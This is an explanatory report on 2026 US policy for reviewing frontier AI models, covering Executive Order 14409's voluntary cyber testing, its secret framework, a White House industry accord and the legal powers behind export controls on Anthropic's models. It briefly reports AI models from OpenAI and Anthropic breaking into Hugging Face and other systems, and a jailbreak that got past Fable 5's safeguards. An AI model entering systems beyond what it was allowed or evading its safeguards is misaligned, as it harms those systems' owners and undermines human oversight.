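# Congressional oversight of the executive branch's AI security policy

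## The institutions and terms involved

Congressional oversight is how the United States Congress finds out what federal agencies are doing, questions the officials responsible and, if it has the votes, changes the agencies' instructions or budgets. In 2026, much of its oversight of AI security concerns one presidential directive. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, companies that build the most capable AI models can choose whether to let the government examine a model's hacking abilities before they release it.

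Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, replied the same day. In the *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he welcomed the testing but called the order a "rehash" of President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, of bipartisan bills, and of the intelligence bills his committee had passed in each of the last three years. He wrote that the intelligence bills directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate advanced models in voluntary partnership with developers, and that Trump's allies had rebuffed the idea in 2024 and 2025. He also worried that the administration might use its new access to pressure companies into changing products or terms of service for partisan ends.

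Warner is involved in this dispute, so his account of who proposed what should be checked against the bills. But in June he and Trump both supported voluntary testing for companies. The harder disagreement in Congress is over whether a voluntary arrangement that depends on a president's signature is enough.

### Models, orders, laws and money

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are sometimes called "frontier labs", as PBS explained in its report on Trump's order. The category changes as the technology advances, so any rule needs a cutoff. Biden's 2023 order based its cutoff on the computing power used to train a model. Trump's order has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber capabilities. *Controlling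 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, points out that the order itself contains no definition.

Pre-release testing means examining a model before its developer makes it widely available. For example, testers might ask the model to find weaknesses in a piece of software and then write the code for an attack. Frontier model review is pre-release testing in which the government looks for security risks. "Release" can be ambiguous, because developers often give a new model to selected partners well before the public gets it.

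An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, for example, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed over the president's veto. Congress has to pass another statute to undo it.

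Congress directs agencies through two kinds of statute. An authorization permits an agency to do something and sets the rules for doing it, often including a ceiling on spending. An appropriation supplies the money, and an agency without one cannot pay for the work it is authorized to do. The June 2026 order provided no money, since Trump made it "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order calls for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and repairing software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for fiscal year 2027.

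Two authorization bills come up often in this subject. The intelligence authorization act sets rules and funding ceilings for the intelligence agencies each year. The National Defense Authorization Act, or annual defense bill, plays a similar role for the military, and Congress often uses it to pass unrelated measures.

A bill normally starts in a committee. At a markup, the committee's members work through the text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. In the Senate, a minority can then use a filibuster to keep the bill from coming to a vote, and ending one generally takes 60 of the 100 senators. The House and Senate must agree on the same text. The president can then veto the bill by refusing to sign it and returning it to Congress, which can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. When Warner writes that his committee "passed" a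 provision, he is describing the markup, and the provision still has to go through the later steps.

### Why software flaws concern intelligence agencies

All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, the method of taking advantage of it an exploit, and the repair a patch. If the software's maker finds the vulnerability first, it can write a patch and send it to customers, but if a criminal or a foreign intelligence service does, every machine running the program stays open to attack until somebody else notices.

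An AI model that finds vulnerabilities speeds up that race for everyone who can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed one, Claude Mythos Preview. It can detect highly complicated vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, which, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. By Anthropic's own count, the model has found thousands of vulnerabilities, though the total does not show how many were serious.

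The NSA has reason to care about both attacking and defending networks. In *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency lists its work as foreign signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals), cybersecurity, and support for computer network operations. It can use an unknown flaw in a foreign government's network to collect intelligence, but it has to help fix the same flaw in an American military network. A tool that finds flaws quickly helps with both jobs, and a rival who obtains it gains the same advantage.

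The Congressional Research Service likens frontier models to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, such as the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on export controls. Early access to a model gives agencies time to look for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it. It also creates a security risk, because federal systems would then hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats in one place, which attackers might target.

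### The agencies

The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. It is both a military support agency and an intelligence agency. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides which models the review covers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy, reported that its priorities changed along with its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new center as a break with regulation, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The testing continued,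 and in May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, in addition to its earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release.

The center has since changed its name again, at least on its website. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes much the same role, as industry's main point of contact for testing. The May 2026 agreements use the older name, CAISI.

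A third agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as utilities and hospitals. Warner was referring to CISA when he accused the administration of dismantling the country's cyber defenses and then discovering that it needed them.

The Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence community and advises the president on intelligence, but does not run the NSA from day to day. On 5 June 2026 Trump directed the director, the NSA and other officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI technologies, as part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on the use of AI for national security. The Senate confirms the director. In July Warner said he would not vote for Trump's nominee, Jay Clayton, though he expected the Republican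 majority to confirm him, according to ABC News' *Sen. Warner says he won't vote to confirm Jay Clayton as DNI* (2026).

### The committees

The Senate created its Intelligence Committee in 1976, and the House created its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977. Both oversee the intelligence agencies, write the intelligence authorization act and do much of their work in closed session because the programs they examine are secret. In the Congress that ends in January 2027, Republican Tom Cotton chairs the Senate committee and Warner is vice chairman, the title of its senior minority member. Republican Rick Crawford chairs the House committee, where Jim Himes is the senior Democrat. The House committee has a subcommittee for the NSA and cyber matters.

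The two commerce committees approach AI as a business matter. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation handles technology policy and oversees NIST, including CAISI. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, communications and interstate commerce, while a separate science committee oversees NIST in the House.

Frontier model review falls on both sides of this division. A bill on how the NSA should evaluate models would naturally go to the intelligence committees, while a bill requiring private companies to submit commercial products for testing would more likely go to the commerce committees, which hear from different witnesses and usually in public. Anyone who wants a single law covering both would have to persuade the chairs of both committees in each chamber.

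### From the 2023 order to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service gives the dates of the main presidential actions, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes several steps between them.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order on national AI policy that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations.
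- March 2026: The White House issues recommendations for AI legislation.
- April 2026: Anthropic previews Claude Mythos Preview.
- 21 May 2026: Trump postpones signing an earlier version of the review order. He says that it could get in the way of the American lead over China, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) recounts.
- 2 June 2026: He signs Executive Order 14409 in private.
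- 1 August 2026: The agencies' deadline arrives for designing the classified test and the voluntary framework.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 1 December 2026: Senate Democrats re-elect Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader.

### The November 2026 elections and the handover

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. The 56 include two independents who caucus with them (Outlook India, *A Third Impeachment?*, 2026). In the House, Democrats led 259 to 173 on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two days later, a recount in Minnesota gave them another seat, making it 260 to 173 (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House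 district following recount*, 2026), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262. Even 259 seats gave the party its largest House majority from an election since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

Democrats take over the committee chairs when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Party leaders settle most assignments informally beforehand, and the House adopts its rules once it meets, as The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. House committee seats usually reflect each party's share of the chamber, so Democrats may heavily outnumber Republicans on some committees. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's founding resolution gives the majority a one-seat edge regardless of the election margin, and Republicans now hold nine seats to the Democrats' eight.

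Warner is in line to chair that committee. In WVTF's *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (2026), he names a safety regime for AI among his first goals. It would include "a rigorous testing regime" before release, drawing on experts from government, the frontier labs and companies that use the tools. He adds that most Americans would not board an airplane that only the airlines had tested. The comparison suggests he wants something firmer than the voluntary partnerships he praised in June, though he does not say whether companies would have to take part.

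His committee may face competition for the subject. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, and in October Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the likely next speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their own jurisdiction. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI failures. A caucus is an informal group of members without a committee's formal powers.

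Democratic committee chairs can open inquiries in January without Republican votes, but passing a law will be harder. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 28 in the House would have to vote against the president. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" but also said he expected to "make deals" eventually, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Deals are most likely on bills that neither side can easily let fail, such as the 12 annual appropriations bills that fund the government.

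## How the June 2026 executive order reviews frontier models

The review is based on Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which takes up less than a page of the Federal Register. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework that would set most of the practical details, and the White House then decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders have to work out how a model moves through the review from the order's wording, press reports, and the few cases that companies have confirmed.

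### Why Trump postponed the order in May

Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April sped up the White House's existing work on AI policy, according to Insurance Journal (2026). White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles led that work. By early June, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Officials wanted agencies to have the model to search their own networks for flaws, but they debated how much the government should test such a model before its public release. They reportedly considered making reviews mandatory.

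David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, raised his objections with the president personally. One concerned an earlier draft's 90-day timeline for companies to submit their models. Several prominent technology executives also objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump didn't specify the changes he wanted when he called off the signing on 21 May, so it is hard to know which objection persuaded him.

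The narrower order he signed twelve days later limited the government's early access to 30 days. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because AI labs could now take part "without delaying new model releases". The 30-day limit therefore seems to be based more on companies' release schedules than on any estimate of how long testers need. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

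### A model's path through the review

The table shows which parts of the procedure are voluntary, which are classified and which Trump left undefined.

| Step | What the order provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The NSA director sets it, using tests of cyber capabilities | Classified |
| Asking whether a model is covered | A developer can ask the government | Voluntary; no office named |
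| Giving the government access | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Voluntary; receiving agency undefined |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government choose together | Voluntary; criteria undefined |
| Sharing assessments | With developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Undefined |
| Responding to a serious risk | No provision | Undefined |

A model counts as a covered frontier model if its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a certain threshold. The NSA director sets this threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, the review would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

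The order doesn't name the classified tests, but public testing gives a rough idea of what they might involve. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models on cryptography, attacks on websites, and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it operates).

The company can't look up the threshold, so it has to ask whether its model is covered. The Federal Register text lets it ask while the model is still under development, but doesn't make clear who answers. The NSA director makes the "determination", which seems to refer to the threshold, while the clause about individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". Insurance Journal takes the order to mean that the director also decides which models can enter the review. That would be sensible, but the order's wording doesn't settle this.

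If its model is covered, the company can then choose whether to give the government access. Trump didn't name an agency to receive the model. He put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the framework and told them to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A company with a CAISI testing agreement could reasonably wonder whether testing there would count as the order's review or whether it would also have to deal with the NSA.

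Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These organizations get the model early, and one reason the order gives for choosing them is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Press accounts differ on when the 30 days fall. Roll Call and the Congressional Research Service follow the order's wording, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes access up to 30 days before models are "released more broadly", and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counts back from public release.

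Suppose the company plans to give its model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 30 January. If the 30 days ran up to the public release instead, access could not begin until 1 April, a month after the banks and utilities received the model. In either case 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government a single day of access would still meet the order's terms.

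Handing over an unreleased model exposes a company to leaks and theft, so Trump told the agencies to include requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service adds that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company couldn't sue under the order if an agency mishandled its secrets, because Section 5 rules out legally enforceable rights against the government. The company would have to rely on other laws or a separate agreement.

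After the tests, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish them or send them to Congress. The order doesn't specify what the agencies should do if a model turns out to be dangerous. They could ask the company to delay the release, fix the problem or restrict who gets the model, but the order gives them no power to require any of these.

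Trump also wrote that nothing in Section 3 should be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This prevents officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for such requirements but doesn't ban them, and Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that Congress has given officials in other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models under export controls.

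### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, two days after the framework's deadline, a White House official said agencies had finished it on time and were discussing next steps with industry, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms went to Washington to go through the document. Forlini called it a draft and thought it was unclear whether the text was final.

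Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials presented the framework at the meeting but didn't let companies keep a copy or let anyone scan or photograph it, so people in the industry were largely relying on memory. They still had basic questions about how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models the framework covered. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

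Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to those they planned to release, which makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to fix problems.

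The framework also excludes open models, which outsiders can download and run on their own computers. The order makes no such exception. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so an open model good enough at hacking could qualify. The exclusion spares open-model developers a process that might slow them down, but it also leaves out the models for which early testing could be most useful. If someone discovers a problem after release, a developer can withdraw or restrict a closed model but can't take back an open model that people have already downloaded.

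The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. This gap became pressing in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. The framework wasn't yet complete when the Hugging Face attack happened, but its review would have been poorly suited to preventing it. The review begins at most 30 days before a planned release, while a model can cause harm at any point during its training and internal testing.

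The administration chose to keep the framework secret. Trump ordered a classified process for testing models, but he didn't classify the framework or require its publication. A White House official told Axios in August that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unreleased on 6 October, when two Democratic senators wrote to the administration about industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

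The White House does not appear to have published it since. On 12 November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials discussed pre-release testing under the June order at a closed meeting of Trump's AI task force, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. The task force also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, hoping companies would report more of them. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, described his work with AI companies on reporting protocols. The administration may therefore fill part of the gap on incidents, though the public might never see the reports companies send to the government.

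### Which companies have taken part

Government testers examined at least two models in the weeks before the framework was ready. CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. At the government's request, OpenAI had first limited the model to a preview for selected partners. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), the company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

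The clearest case of a review since August is that of OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company has placed at its own "critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed the model, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review "a productive process" and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He also said working closely with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

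Altman's account suggests OpenAI was comfortable with the review, but it doesn't show that the review made Astra safer. He didn't describe what the officials found or say whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The results of the earlier reviews also appear to be private. Without these results, Congress and the public can't judge whether the testers are finding serious problems or whether companies are fixing them.

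### The administration's case for a voluntary review

Trump opened the order by attributing American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, the government can learn about dangerous capabilities by cooperating with developers, while a licensing system would slow them down and help China catch up. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance similarly argued in September for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

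The order applies only to models above the classified threshold, and people familiar with the framework told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. The White House denies that it approves the models it does examine. In July, after a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

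That describes the order correctly, but it is less convincing as an account of how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The company limited its first release at the government's request and said this wasn't its preferred approach. A company may comply with a request because it knows the government has other ways to restrict its product. The cooperation that the White House presents as proof that voluntary review works may therefore depend partly on the threat of restrictions.

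The administration's argument about speed is stronger. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI after helping lead its safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". If so, a company might have a successor ready before a 90-day review of the old model was over. But Robinson was arguing for binding law. He thought short intervals between models gave companies less time to deal with serious safety problems, and he didn't trust them to police themselves.

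Critics have also attacked the order's secrecy and its lack of a clear purpose. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organization, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The rules are voluntary under the order's text. The framework is also secret, but his objection to that concerns how the White House carried out the order, because officials could publish the framework without revealing the classified tests.

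John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. He compared the review to security researchers privately telling a software company about a flaw so that it can write a patch before the flaw becomes public. That works because there is a specific mistake to fix, whereas a model's general skill at hacking has no obvious patch. Part of the answer is in the order. Hospitals, banks and utilities could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers had it, and the Treasury-led clearinghouse could help distribute the patches. But Trump didn't connect the clearinghouse to the review, and he gave no instructions for a model so capable that a few weeks of patching would not be enough.

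Critics also complain that secrecy favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from the left and the right want the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has seen the document can plan its releases around it, while a rival that wasn't invited may not know whether its model is covered. The advantage is probably modest for now, since smaller firms attended the August meeting and the framework exempts open models. It would grow if the government began to favor companies that took part, for example when awarding contracts.

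### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, after months of incidents involving AI agents, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is 308 words long, and Trump described it as "almost a constitution".

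Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to adopt. The companies will monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and try to prevent them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board will then review the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

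The accord fills some gaps in the June order. It applies during training, before the government's review begins, and it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. This kind of monitoring might have caught the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. But companies run or pay for the checks in all four layers themselves, and the accord doesn't give government testers any more access to models. It also applies only to the six signatories, and Microsoft, which attended the August meeting on the framework, isn't one of them.

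No agency can penalize a company simply for breaking the accord, which is voluntary and is neither a statute nor a regulation. Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The closest thing to a legal risk may be the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a signatory publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the commission might argue that the company had deceived its customers, but it would have to prove its case under consumer protection law.

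Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law". It does create commitments that outsiders can check. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration's task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. Each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models by 31 December. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 1 February, about four weeks after Democrats take over the committees in Congress.

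## What a president can require of AI developers without a new law

An executive order binds the agencies that work for the president. Trump could, for example, order the NSA to design tests for frontier models and remove officials who refused. A private company has to obey only if the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president power over its conduct. No federal statute yet requires developers to submit their models for testing before release. *AI Regulation in Development*, a review of the June 2026 order by the law firm Haug Partners, suggests that the president may lack the power to make companies take part without new legislation.

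Presidents can also use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports and choosing military suppliers. In 2026 the administration used both powers against Anthropic. Neither action forced the company to submit a model for review, but both gave every developer a reason to take the government's requests seriously.

### Youngstown and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the military would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure. Truman's lawyers relied on his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him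 six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done about the subject, and he described three situations:

- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
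- Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its weakest, because it has to come from the Constitution alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take property, and in 1947 had decided against including a general seizure power in its law on labor disputes.

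Suppose a president ordered every developer to give the NSA 30 days of access to a frontier model before releasing it. The order would be strongest if Congress had passed a statute authorizing compulsory testing. Without one, the president could try to rely on an older law, but only for the parts of the order that the law covered. For example, a law that lets the government collect information might support a demand for test results, but not a ban on releasing the model until officials had finished their own tests.

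If no statute applied, the order would fall into the zone of twilight. The president would probably argue that a model able to break into military networks is a national security matter, and courts often defer to presidents on those. But the order would control what a private company sells to the public. That makes it less like a decision about the armed forces and more like Truman's seizure of the mills, which the Supreme Court struck down even though the country was at war.

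A company would try to move the case into the last category by showing that Congress had rejected compulsory testing. Bills that never passed would be weak evidence, since most bills fail without a vote. A statute establishing voluntary testing would be much stronger evidence, because the company could argue that Congress had considered testing and left the choice to developers. Enacting the voluntary NSA testing in the Senate Intelligence Committee's bills could therefore make it harder for a later president to require testing by order, unless Congress added a clause preserving the president's other powers.

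### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help the government obtain supplies for national defense. One section lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to carry out the act. President Biden relied on the act in his 2023 order, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models above a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The reports would cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring the reports every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

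Officials can use the information power only for the act's purposes, such as finding out whether American industry can meet defense needs. Commerce could plausibly argue that it needs to know what frontier models can do, because the military uses them and has to defend against them. Officials cannot use the power to delay a release. The maximum fine for deliberately refusing to provide information is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but a conviction can also bring up to a year in prison.

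Another part of the act lets the government require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. The Pentagon might be able to use it to obtain a model a developer already sells. It's much less clear that officials could use it to make a developer retrain a model or remove its safeguards, since that would mean demanding a product the company doesn't make.

Most of the act is temporary. In 2018 Congress renewed the temporary provisions until 30 September 2025, so any use of these powers since then depends on a later extension.

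### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Even if an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, Commerce treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country.

Commerce can act quickly and privately under this law by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which is a notice that the company needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. People who willfully violate the law can go to prison. Congress also exempted most decisions under the law from the ordinary procedures for challenging agencies in court.

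These export controls are suited to keeping a model from foreigners, but they don't give Commerce a general power to keep it from Americans. Commerce's rules also generally exclude software and technology that a developer has already published, so they work poorly for controlling open models.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Biden's 2023 order used these powers to seek reports from American cloud companies when foreign customers trained powerful models on the companies' computers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to require these reports in January 2024.

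The act would be much harder to apply to an American lab selling a model to an American hospital, because the sale may involve no foreign interest. Congress also prohibited presidents from using the act to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions that Trump had imposed on the video app TikTok, partly because of this exception. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the text its model produces, though the argument would be less convincing if the output were a working cyberweapon.

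### Government purchasing

The government also has influence as a customer. A president could tell agencies to buy only models that had gone through frontier model review, provided the condition complied with procurement law. A developer could refuse the review and continue selling to everyone else. But companies that work for the government may use the developer's products, so a developer that loses federal approval can lose private customers as well.

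### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary review order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. After private negotiations, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

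The government was concerned about a reported "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the problem as narrow, said that other models had similar weaknesses, and complained that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

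Commerce never published the directive. Anthropic said that it cited "national security authorities", and Just Security thought the Export Control Reform Act was the most likely basis because Lutnick had reportedly issued the directive. An "is informed" letter would explain the speed and secrecy, but Just Security describes the power to send such letters as covering activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, while the reported concern was hacking. Commerce may have relied on another part of its export rules, or on a broad theory of what the models could help people build, but outsiders can't tell without the text.

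Export attorney Dilyn Loveless set out the government's best case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use product they are meant for. On this view, if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, it would be prudent to stop access before settling the technical argument.

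It is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A person using Fable 5 online sends it questions and receives answers, but the model stays on the company's servers. In earlier guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department generally treated remote use of software as a service, not as an export of the software. The government could reply that the answers might contain controlled technology, but that would justify controls on some answers more easily than a ban on every conversation with a foreigner. Anthropic complied and then negotiated, so no court had to decide the question.

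The government relied even less on formal law when it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, and neither side publicly identified a legal power that required it. OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor to withdraw two products, and the informal request gave it no written decision to challenge. Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked in their letter what legal authority officials rely on when they informally seek changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls.

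### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The conflict over military use began earlier and did reach the courts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

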